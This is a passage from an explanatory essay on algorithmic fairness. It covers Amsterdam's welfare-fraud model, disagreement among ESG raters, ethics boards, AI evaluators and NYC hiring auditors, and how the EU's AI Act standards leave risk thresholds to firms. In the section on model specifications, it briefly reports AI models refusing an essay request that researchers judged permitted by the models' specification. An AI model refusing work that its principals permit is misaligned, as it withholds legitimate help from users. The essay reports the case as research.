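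The gap between those results comes from the base rates. The published figures imply that investigators considered about 47 per cent of Dutch citizens' files worth investigating, and 60 per cent of non-citizens' files. A smaller share of non-citizens could therefore be wrongly flagged, which kept the city's figure down. A non-citizen whose file was not worth investigating would have had good reason to prefer the FPR.

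To correct the bias, the analysts changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among harmless cases, they did the opposite. This nearly closed the gap on the city's measure, but the gap in the share of wrong flags grew substantially. Full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, also did worse.

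Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. The theorems show that software can't close every gap while base rates differ, but more accurate software can narrow several at once. Amsterdam's reweighting of old cases didn't make its software more accurate.

In the live pilot, from June to August 2023, the bias shifted to women and Dutch citizens. Human caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups more often when the city tested the caseworkers. Nobody has convincingly explained the reversal. The city had promised in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model would be better than staff at spotting applications worth investigating. Instead, investigations increased and the share that found something hardly changed.

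Calibration was part of the problem. More than half of the cases in the training data had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The model's scores were therefore too high for ordinary applicants, and the cut-off of 0.56 sent too many of them to investigators. Raising the cut-off would have been easy, but it wouldn't necessarily have removed the new bias. Because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers, the city couldn't compare the two during the pilot.

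### An objection that no metric could meet

The Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, had turned against the project long before these results. City staff first presented it to the 15 members in the autumn of 2021. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Anke van der Vliet, a council member, told reporters in the account published by the Pulitzer Center. The city acted on some of the council's criticisms by cutting the number of variables and removing age from the model. The members still opposed the project after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they asked the city to stop.

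The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about being treated worse than someone else, from non-comparative ones, about being treated worse than anyone should be. All the metrics in the table are comparative. The council's main complaint, that the experiment was disproportionate and affected fundamental rights, was non-comparative, so wrongly investigating an equal share of every group would not have resolved it.

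The complaint is stronger than it may sound, because only about 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent. Suppose, with invented figures, that software catches 80 per cent of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest ones in every group. Among 1,000 applications, it would catch 24 of the 30 fraudulent ones and also flag 97 honest people. About four out of five flags would be wrong, even though the groups were treated equally. Smart Check looked for serious mistakes as well as fraud, so its flags would have been right more often, but that may not matter to an honest applicant who has to hand over bank statements.

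Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system in the group. He may have been right that no version would have satisfied the council, but we would expect the same if its members objected to the project on principle. The city could have debated their reason, but a bias test could not answer it, because the choice of metric settled only how to distribute investigations that the council thought should not happen.

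### When equal treatment is the mistake

The standard fairness measures suit software that repeatedly makes one kind of decision. A language model may explain a recipe to one person and the law to another, so there is often no single outcome to predict and no obvious false positive. Meding reports that some researchers have applied the standard measures to language models on sorting tasks, while others argue that these models can't be fair at all because people use them in so many settings.

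A common fairness test changes the group mentioned in a question and checks that the model's answer stays the same. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan and colleagues argue that this is sometimes the wrong test. American law requires men to register for a possible military draft and generally exempts women, so a model that gives both the same answer about registration is wrong. They also suggest that calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, because the first insult draws on a familiar prejudice.

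Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of questions, about 16,000 in all, to test whether models treat groups differently when they should, and only then. They tested ten models and found that the usual fairness tests don't measure this ability. Some methods for reducing bias could weaken it, because a model that has learned to ignore group differences may ignore the relevant ones too. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current products, but the problem with the usual tests doesn't depend on the model.

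Anyone can look up the answer to the draft question, but the researchers had to decide what counted as a correct answer to the question about insults. An official applying the 2025 order against "woke AI" might mark some answers to such questions the opposite way. Wang and colleagues therefore keep questions of fact separate from questions of value. If a developer averaged the results for both into one fairness score, nobody could tell whether a model had got the law wrong or had only disagreed with the people who wrote the test.

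## Do people who share a list reach the same verdicts?

Angelina Wang and colleagues could keep questions of fact apart from questions of value because they wrote the questions themselves. When several judges apply the same criteria to a real company or piece of software, fact and value are mixed. Researchers have compared the verdicts of rating agencies, research ethics boards, AI models and hiring auditors, and in each group, judges with similar or identical criteria often disagreed. Differences in values explain some of the disagreement, but some judges had misread a rule or not checked carefully.

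### Six ratings of one company

Investors who want to avoid polluters or bad employers often rely on ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 companies. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agencies' ratings always rose and fell together, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings, which estimate how likely a company is to default on its debts, have a correlation of 0.99 between agencies.

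The ESG agencies don't all use the same list, so some disagreement is unsurprising. Berg and colleagues split the disagreement into three parts. Scope covers differences over what belongs on the list, such as when one agency looks at lobbying and another doesn't. Weight covers differences over how much each item should count. Measurement covers differences in how two agencies score an item they both list. One may judge labour practices by staff turnover, for example, and another by how many labour disputes end up in court.

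To separate the three, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, calculated each agency's score for each company in each category, and estimated the weights that best reproduced its overall ratings. They could then compare any two ratings category by category. Suppose, with invented figures, that two agencies rate a mining company on a scale where 0 is average. Agency A gives it 2 for labour practices, with a weight of 0.6, and 1 for lobbying, with a weight of 0.3, which makes 1.5. Agency B gives it −1 for labour practices, with a weight of 0.4, and ignores lobbying, which makes −0.4. The gap of 1.9 breaks down like this:

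| Source of the gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: only A counts lobbying | 0.3 × 1 | 0.3 |
| Measurement: different scores for labour practices, at a common weight of 0.5 | 0.5 × (2 − (−1)) | 1.5 |
| Weight: different weights for labour practices | (0.6 − 0.5) × 2 − (0.4 − 0.5) × (−1) | 0.1 |

Across all pairs of real agencies, measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the divergence, scope for 38 per cent and weight for 6 per cent. Even if the agencies signed a single list and agreed on how much each item should count, more than half of their disagreement would probably remain. Moody's and Refinitiv already seem to have very similar ideas of what ESG is about, and measurement accounts for 79 per cent of the divergence between them.

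The figure of 56 per cent depends on the statistical method. Berg and colleagues got similar results with data from 2017 and with another organisation's categories, but when they used a different method, scope mattered as much as measurement. Better information may not reduce disagreement much. Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi found in 2022 that agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more.

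Choosing between staff turnover and court cases depends partly on construct validity and partly on what a good employer owes its workers, so the large share of divergence that comes from measurement supports the view that lists move disagreement into metrics. But some of the divergence has causes other than disagreement about values. The agencies' data correlated at only 0.59 on whether the same person chairs a company's board and runs the company, which is a matter of public record. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in the others. This "rater effect" explains about 15 per cent of the variation in category scores. It could arise because each analyst covers whole companies and forms a general impression of them, or because some agencies mark a company down whenever it leaves a question unanswered.

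Credit rating agencies may agree more than ESG raters because a company either defaults or doesn't, so the agencies eventually find out who was right. Berg (2025), in a later piece also called *Aggregate Confusion*, expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because they have no single outcome like this to be checked against. But credit agencies also benefit from a century of increasingly standard financial reporting, and the comparison can't show how much each factor contributes.

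### One study, many boards

Before American researchers can study people, an institutional review board at each hospital or university usually has to approve their plans. The boards all apply the same federal regulations, which draw on the principles in the Belmont Report. They are a good test of the defenders' favourite example because they have to apply those principles separately, whereas the eleven commissioners who wrote the report worked as a single committee.

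Lee Green and colleagues reported in 2006 that they had submitted one study for approval at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed it to qualify for expedited review, in which one or two experienced board members read the proposal instead of the full board. Ten sites gave it expedited review and 31 required a full review. One exempted it from review, which the regulations didn't allow, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took from 52 to 798 days.

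*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes a milder case, a study of quality improvement at 14 US sites. Twelve boards used expedited review and two held a full meeting. Eleven sites required documented consent from participants and three didn't.

One way to compare these results is to calculate how often two boards picked at random would have made the same choice. In Patel's study, 12 boards agreed on expedited review, which makes 66 matching pairs, and the other two agreed with each other, which adds one more. That is 67 of the 91 possible pairs, or 74 per cent. The figure is 64 per cent for documented consent and 56 per cent for the type of review in Green's study.

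Defenders of shared lists can point out that although the boards disagreed about how closely to examine the research and what participants should sign, only one site in either study turned it down. But both studies were low-risk, so the boards had little reason to refuse. A trial of a dangerous drug in children might also have divided them on whether to approve it.

Some of the disagreements weren't about ethics. The site that exempted Green's study did so by mistake, and Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and different readings of the regulations may have delayed researchers in submitting their plans. Boards are also supposed to consider local conditions, such as state law and the patients a hospital serves, so two boards with the same values could reasonably reach different verdicts.

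Counting only the sites that end up in a study can make ethics boards look more united than they are. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports on hospitals in several countries that considered joining a clinical study called PARITY. Of 60 boards, 44 were willing to waive individual consent and 16 weren't. At hospitals that joined, 82 per cent of boards were willing, compared with 47 per cent at hospitals that didn't. Looking only at the hospitals that joined would therefore miss half of the 16 unwilling boards. The countries have different laws, so this isn't a test of whether people applying the same rules agree.

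Dealing with many boards also takes a lot of work. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* describes four related projects on treating depression, in which researchers sent 13 boards more than 100 applications, amendments and renewals in six years. Since 2020, federal rules have required most federally funded studies at several American sites to use a single board. That spares researchers from conflicting verdicts, but the other boards may still think the chosen board is wrong.

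### One rulebook and three readers

A longer, more detailed document might leave judges less to disagree about. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its AI models should behave, with general principles, specific rules and worked examples. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations where the principles in such documents conflict.

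Researchers started with 3,307 values that earlier research had identified in conversations with the AI model Claude, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, they had an AI model write a request that made it hard to honour both values, then two more versions in which the user favoured one value or the other. In one request, doing what the user asks conflicts with sound business judgment. The user is about to address their company's board and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs.

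Zhang and colleagues gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For each request, one of the twelve, Claude 4 Opus, wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it. The researchers automatically scored the models' answers on this scale, then measured how widely the twelve scores varied. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of about 300,000 distinct requests, and most of them disagreed on more than 70,000.

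The four companies don't train their models on the same document, so those totals are less relevant to shared lists than they seem. Zhang and colleagues ran a closer test. They gave three models from different companies OpenAI's full specification and asked whether each of 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48 per cent of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 37 per cent and o3 with 36 per cent. Each pair of models agreed on between 68 and 77 per cent of the answers.

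The evaluators found a problem with 40 per cent of the answers on average, so two of them would have agreed 52 per cent of the time by chance alone (0.4² + 0.6²). They actually agreed 72 per cent of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares the improvement over chance with the largest improvement possible:

$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42$

So the evaluators got a little under half of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

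They disagreed, for example, about a science curriculum for a parent who wanted to teach children at home without mentioning evolution or climate change. The evaluator o3 approved it because it contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the specification's rules on factual accuracy. Claude was more lenient about an answer on how banks score loan applications, while o3 objected that it didn't include a warning to consult a financial adviser. Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the principles, and few from oversight. The examples support this conclusion, though it rests on the researchers' own judgment.

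With evaluators this divided, the result depends heavily on the voting rule. Zhang and colleagues looked at the requests on which OpenAI's five models differed most. All five models had broken the specification in 9.7 per cent of these cases by a majority vote of the evaluators, and in 49.4 per cent if one evaluator's objection was enough.

Models can also give the same response while breaking the specification they share. All five of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think the refusal broke the specification's rule that models should present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion, though many people would applaud it. Agreement on a verdict is therefore weak evidence that the shared text produced it.

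Zhang and colleagues wrote their requests to cause trouble, so the results can't show how often evaluators disagree about ordinary requests. Newer models might also agree more, and models are only stand-ins for people. But the models processed the whole specification every time, while few human committees would read all of it, so the models' disagreements are hard to attribute to unread rules.

### A bias audit without a pass mark

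New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish selection ratios for their hiring software but sets no minimum, is more specific than a list of values. Each year, an independent auditor must calculate how often the software selects people of each sex and racial group, or gives them above-average scores, and divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. But Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

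Auditors even did the division differently. A ratio should never be above 1, because no group can do better than the most successful one. Yet Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found at least one ratio above 1 in 54 per cent of the 116 audits they collected, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when identifying the most successful. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

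Two auditors can use the same data and the same definition and still reach different verdicts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool selects 50 per cent of white applicants, 40 per cent of Black applicants and 60 per cent of Pacific Islanders, who make up 1 per cent of the total. If an auditor compares every group with the Pacific Islanders, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. If another auditor leaves the Pacific Islanders out of the comparison, the ratio is 0.8, which passes.

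Employers also judge for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies if the software's output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Some of the other employers may have been breaking the law, while others may not have used such software or may have decided that theirs didn't count. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation is right. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23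 said the law didn't apply to them.

The published results are also probably not typical. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some of those auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. An employer with a low ratio has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, because of the risk of a lawsuit. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits, which is compatible with the earlier result because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.

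The State Comptroller provided a more direct comparison in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency that enforces the law reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The city's reviewers hadn't used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so carelessness explains the gap better than a difference in values does.

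Better procedures could narrow that gap. The agency has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include staff training and written procedures. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the agency's enforcement in general to become more aggressive and sophisticated. But even a well-trained inspector can only establish whether an employer has calculated and published a ratio correctly, because the law doesn't specify whether a ratio of 0.75 is acceptable.

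### Telling mistakes from values

To find out why judges disagree, a researcher can start by showing them some of the same cases twice, a few weeks apart. Suppose two of the invented city's caseworkers each reach the same verdict 85 per cent of the time on seeing a file again. If they also agree with each other 85 per cent of the time, inconsistency is enough to explain their disagreements. If they agree with each other only 70 per cent of the time, they also disagree for some other reason.

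Sunstein admired judges for agreeing on who wins, but *Noise* (2021), which he wrote with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, is about how often they disagree. The book distinguishes judges who are harsher than their colleagues in general, judges who are harsher only in certain kinds of case, and judges whose verdicts change from day to day. Telling the first two apart takes many judges and many cases. Green's single study can't separate them, because a site that insisted on a full review might do so for every proposal or might have disliked something about this one.

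The next step is to give everyone the same facts. If the ESG agencies scored labour practices from one shared file and their scores converged, their earlier disagreement would have been mainly about the facts. Ethics boards could likewise judge the same imaginary hospital, so that none had local knowledge the others lacked.

Researchers can also give a random half of the judges more training or a more precise rule. One sentence about which groups to compare would probably eliminate most of the impossible ratios in New York. But a more precise rule can also produce agreement by making the value judgment in advance. If Marta's bank tells its clerks to name the facts that did most to lower her score, they will write similar letters, but only because whoever wrote the instruction decided against the consumer organisation, which wanted the letters to name the facts she could most easily change.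 So if disagreement falls after training, that doesn't prove the judges had been making mistakes. This hardly matters with a surgical checklist, because everyone in the operating room wants the same result.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings for a related reason. They think it would lock in an imperfect measure, let companies manipulate it and remove the incentive to find a better one. They also find useful information in the ratings despite the noise. If the agencies' errors were random, an investor could average several ratings and most of the errors would cancel out. The rater effect suggests that the errors aren't entirely random. And if two agencies disagree about what makes a good employer, the average of their ratings may not match anyone's definition.

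To show that values help explain the different verdicts, researchers would have to measure them before the judging starts. They could ask each caseworker how many needless checks would be as bad as one missed error, then hand out files that state the probability of an error. If the caseworkers who said "four" flag more of the disputed files than those who said "two", with the same training and facts, values explain part of the difference. The question has to be this concrete because, in the experiment on the four principles of medical ethics, the weights people gave the principles in the abstract didn't predict their choices.

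None of the comparisons of raters, boards, models and auditors included judges who worked without criteria, so we can't tell from them whether the criteria helped. Perhaps ethics boards with no regulations would disagree far more than Green's 43 sites did. The effect of criteria would be easiest to test with AI evaluators. A researcher could have them judge the same answers fifty times with the specification, fifty times without it, and fifty times with one disputed passage rewritten. People might respond differently from AI evaluators in all three conditions.

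## Who sets the thresholds in Europe's AI standards?

The European Union has given much of the work of writing more precise AI rules to a committee of engineers, lawyers and company employees. Its AI Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include software that scores loan applicants, ranks job candidates or helps an authority decide who gets a benefit. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 9 requires that the risk left over after precautions "is judged to be acceptable". The Act gives no figure for either. The committee, JTC 21, writes standards that firms can follow to show that they comply, but its draft on risk management lets each firm decide how much risk is acceptable.

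### How a private text gets legal force

In 1985 the EU began limiting its product laws to "essential requirements" and leaving the technical details to standards. Toys show why this can work well. Under EU law, toys for children under three must not have parts that a child could swallow or inhale. The toy standard, EN 71-1, describes a cylinder just under 32 millimetres wide, and a loose part that fits entirely inside it fails the test. Politicians left the width to engineers. Choosing it involved a value judgment, because a wider cylinder would protect a few more children and ban a few more toys, but toymakers, parents and politicians all want to prevent toddlers from choking.

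The AI Act uses the same method. The European Commission described it in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks for a standard from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, and their joint committee, JTC 21, writes a draft. The national bodies collect public comments and vote. Commission officials then compare the finished text with the Act and, if they are satisfied, publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a firm that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

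Firms may prove their compliance without following the standards. In practice, though, a standard can be the only way to prove it. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, made this point in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened an inquiry into the AI standards in September 2025. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and ruled in 2024 that the public interest in reading them overrides the objections to releasing them.

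Most "providers", the Act's term for firms that develop AI systems, will also assess their own compliance. An outside body must inspect a system only in limited cases, such as some biometric software and AI built into products that already need an inspection. So a firm can start selling a tool that ranks job candidates without anyone outside the firm looking at the pass mark.

In the letter, Anjinho rejects the assumption behind all this, that legislators can settle the questions of value and leave only technical ones to a committee. Anjinho wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how people should design and use high-risk systems, because the Commission had asked for standards that protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

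### Acceptable to whom?

Article 9 uses the phrase "judged to be acceptable" without identifying who judges. JTC 21's draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, gives that role to providers. It requires them to set criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

This has a respectable precedent in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, whose wording it closely follows. No single figure could suit both a hiring tool and a border control system, for the same reason that Jeffrey's doctor and vet need different levels of certainty about a vaccine. A firm that has to write down its criteria before testing will also find it harder to change them after a bad result.

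But medical devices differ from most high-risk AI. A patient with a pacemaker bears both the risk and the benefit, so a manufacturer can weigh one against the other for the same person. Outside bodies also inspect the riskier devices before they go on sale. If the invented city buys its benefits software from the firm, the city saves money, the claimants undergo the needless checks, and the firm sets the criterion and then assesses itself.

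The city's figures show how much freedom that gives the firm. The software's false positive rate for recent arrivals was 12.5 per cent at first and 7.5 per cent after the adjustment, while the rate for settled residents stayed at 5.6 per cent. If the firm caps every group's rate at 15 per cent, both versions pass. At 10 per cent, only the adjusted version passes, and at 5 per cent, neither does. The firm could probably defend any of these limits in its paperwork, and prEN 18228 gives no reason to prefer one.

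An authority could still reject an absurd criterion. The Act even lets authorities take action against a system that meets every requirement but endangers people. However, they would have to argue with a firm that had followed the official standard, and they couldn't point to a numerical threshold the firm had missed.

The draft on bias, prEN 18283, raises a similar problem. Article 10 of the Act requires providers to look for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination, but the draft covers bias that the provider or the "deployer" (the organisation that uses the system) does not want.

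JTC 21 needed some word like "unwanted" because many differences between groups are harmless or useful. A tool that looks for early signs of osteoporosis should flag more older women than young men. But someone has to decide which differences are unwanted, and the draft names only the seller and the buyer. Suppose the firm and the city decide that the gap between 12.5 and 5.6 per cent simply reflects more errors in one group's forms. They could argue that the gap isn't unwanted, so the draft doesn't require them to act on it. The claimants' association may want the gap closed, but the association neither sells nor uses the software. And since fairness metrics conflict when base rates differ, the firm and the city will usually have to accept at least one gap.

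Discrimination law would still apply, whatever the firm and the city wanted, and a court might well find the gap illegal. But a new arrival would first have to discover the gap.

### The Commission's own checklist

Commission officials review JTC 21's drafts with a checklist that the standards bodies and the Commission originally agreed for outside consultants. Under the checklist, standards should fit EU law without interpreting it or repeating it unsuitably. Their wording should be clear and leave no room for arbitrary choices, and their tests should be reproducible and show objectively whether a system meets the legal requirements.

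A committee that takes both demands seriously will struggle with a word like "acceptable". These are four clauses it could write:

| Possible clause | Does it interpret the law? | What choice does it leave? |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining risk must be acceptable | No, but it repeats the law | All of it |
| The provider must set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk | Very little | The criteria |
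| No group's false positive rate may exceed 10 per cent | Yes | None |
| The provider must measure each group's false positive rate by a stated method and publish it | A little, by choosing the metric | What to do about the result |

A defender of the checklist can reply that a firm that picks 10 per cent after consulting claimants, and writes down its reasons, has hardly made an arbitrary choice. That is a fair reading of "arbitrary", and prEN 18228 would be acceptable under it. But it is harder to reconcile with the demand for tests that show compliance objectively, because two careful firms with different thresholds could test the same software, get the same figure and reach opposite conclusions.

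The two demands are compatible for measurement. JTC 21 can specify how many cases a provider must test, which groups to compare and how to calculate the rate, precisely enough that any competent laboratory would get the same answer. The demands are compatible for the threshold only if the law sets it. If it doesn't, the committee must either choose a number, and so decide what the Act means by "acceptable", or leave that decision to somebody else.

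Another criterion on the checklist is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties rather than the competence or resources of the firm that makes it. This suits toys better than AI. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers to run a quality management system, a set of procedures inside a firm, so a standard for it has to deal mainly with the firm.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials used the checklist to review all the existing drafts. The main problems they found were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Some of these are ordinary editing problems, but a committee told not to interpret the law will find it hard to know how much detail to provide.

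### A different idea of risk

The Commission had hoped to save time by using international standards where they fitted. One candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which describes how an organisation should manage its work on AI. Officials concluded that it would not meet the needs of Article 17 because it had a fundamentally different concept of risk and a different overall purpose.

International management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which each organisation sets for itself. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose Marta's bank refuses loans to a thousand people who would have repaid them. If each loan is small, the bank loses little profit, so the risk to its objectives is slight. But some of those people may lose a flat or never open a café. A manager using the first definition could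 honestly report that the risk was under control, while a regulator using the second could call it serious.

This is better evidence of concealed disagreement than the expert group's red lines, since a buyer who read that a firm "manages AI risk" could not have told which risk it meant. It also shows that people can uncover such a disagreement when they have a reason to look. The Commission had to decide whether following ISO/IEC 42001 should have a legal effect, so its officials compared the definitions instead of the vocabulary.

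Rejecting the standard solved only part of the problem. Under prEN 18228, a provider must consider harm to other people, as the Act requires, but still decides how much of that harm is acceptable. A firm under commercial pressure could use the right definition of risk and still choose a limit that mainly protects its sales.

The American equivalent is more open about this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI, including validity, safety, transparency and fairness, but states that it does not prescribe "risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. NIST expects laws, industry norms and an organisation's own priorities to influence that level. The framework adds that people should stop developing or using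 a system with unacceptable risks until they can manage them, but organisations still have to judge when risks are unacceptable.

So an American firm and a European one may both end up choosing their own thresholds, but the legal benefits differ. Following NIST's voluntary framework creates no presumption of compliance under federal law, although a Texas law in force since January 2026 gives some protection to firms that follow the framework and find their own violations. A European provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of compliance throughout the EU. Letting organisations set their own risk tolerance is easier to defend in voluntary guidance than in a standard that helps decide whether they have obeyed the law.

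### A failed vote and a later deadline

After ISO/IEC 42001 was ruled out, JTC 21 wrote its own quality management standard, prEN 18286. CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025) gives 30 October 2025 as the opening date of the enquiry, the stage at which national bodies gather comments and first vote. The draft failed the vote and drew 1,288 comments.

We can't tell from that total how many commenters had different values, since people also write to standards committees about definitions, cross-references and punctuation. But it is a lot of objections to a document about procedures, and a draft that set a maximum false positive rate for hiring software would probably have attracted more.

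The standards bodies had hoped for a quicker result. A week before the enquiry opened, they announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. A small group of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and any standard approved at the enquiry stage could skip the second, formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that JTC 21 would then address the comments in the standard's next version and start preparing that version immediately after publication.

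The standards bodies called the shortcut temporary, and it has a practical defence, because firms can't follow a standard that doesn't exist. But if the Commission cited a standard approved this way, firms would get the presumption of conformity from the first version, and objectors would have to wait for the second version for any changes. National bodies could still block a draft by voting against it at the enquiry. They did this with prEN 18286, so it had to go through the formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026.

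EN 18286 passed this time. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it at the end of July as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, and it became applicable on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC lists risk management, cybersecurity and record-keeping among the subjects of the remaining standards.

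EN 18286, the first AI standard with legal force in the EU, covers governance, documentation and control of a system from design to retirement. It helps firms organise their decisions and keep records, without which they couldn't show anyone what their tests found. But it leaves the thresholds for later, so a provider could follow it perfectly and still sell software that flags one innocent claimant in eight, if that was within the limit the provider had chosen.

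The delay also changed the law. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The legislators said that late standards and late national arrangements for supervision had made compliance more burdensome than they had expected (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation 2026/1744*, 2026).

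Job applicants and borrowers will wait another sixteen months for their legal protections, partly because a committee failed to finish standards that officially only fill in details. The delay gives JTC 21 time to reconsider what its drafts leave to providers, but it could also use that time to hurry the remaining drafts through, and the new timetable does not require it to add thresholds.

### Who sits on JTC 21?

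In its January 2025 report *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying in Brussels, counted 143 committee members, of whom 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

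Both results could be correct, even though they look contradictory. In an invented example, a committee has 45 company employees, 15 self-employed consultants and 40 people from charities, universities and public bodies. Counting the consultants with the companies gives business 60 per cent of the seats, while counting them as independents puts 55 per cent of the seats outside industry. The two counts may also have covered different people, because not everyone answers questionnaires. The argument about who chooses the metrics has therefore turned into one about how to measure industry's share of the seats.

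The best way to settle this would be to ask the consultants who pays them. Corporate Europe Observatory wants them to disclose their clients and JTC 21 to publish its minutes and its members' affiliations. The Commission replied that it doesn't hold the affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about who else attended and whom they work for.

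Headcounts are only a rough guide to influence, because drafting takes years of meetings and a large company can pay somebody to attend them all. The EU tries to compensate by funding four organisations that represent other interests in standards work of every kind. On average, the organisation for consumers receives €1.37 million a year, the one for environmental groups €833,000, the one for trade unions €366,000 and the one for small businesses €1.65 million. The small business organisation leads the working group that is drafting the standards on risk management and quality management. That is a useful counterweight to Microsoft or Google, but small firms also sell AI and have at least as much reason to want standards that are cheap to follow. None of the four organisations can vote, because only the national bodies have that right.

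The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, raised a different objection in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023). It warned that the Act's vague requirements would leave decisions about fundamental rights to standards committees with little expertise in the subject, and that civil society groups would find it hard to take part. Giving these groups more seats would help with the second problem, but JTC 21 still wouldn't be a good place to decide how many innocent people may have their benefits delayed, because the people affected didn't elect any of its members and can't remove them.

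The Commission's main defence is that turning law into technical specifications takes people who know the technology, and that firms are the standards' main users. This is convincing for technical choices, since somebody who has never trained a model is badly placed to design a test of its accuracy. It is much less convincing for setting a limit on needless checks, because someone can know how the software works without knowing how bad a needless check is.

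The Commission also refuses to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, which require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest. It says such a requirement would keep AI developers off JTC 21. That seems exaggerated, because companies supplied almost half the members of the expert group that argued over red lines, and the expert group rules allow organisations to take part openly as representatives of an interest. The committee could keep its industry experts and publish where they work.

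### What the Ombudsman decided

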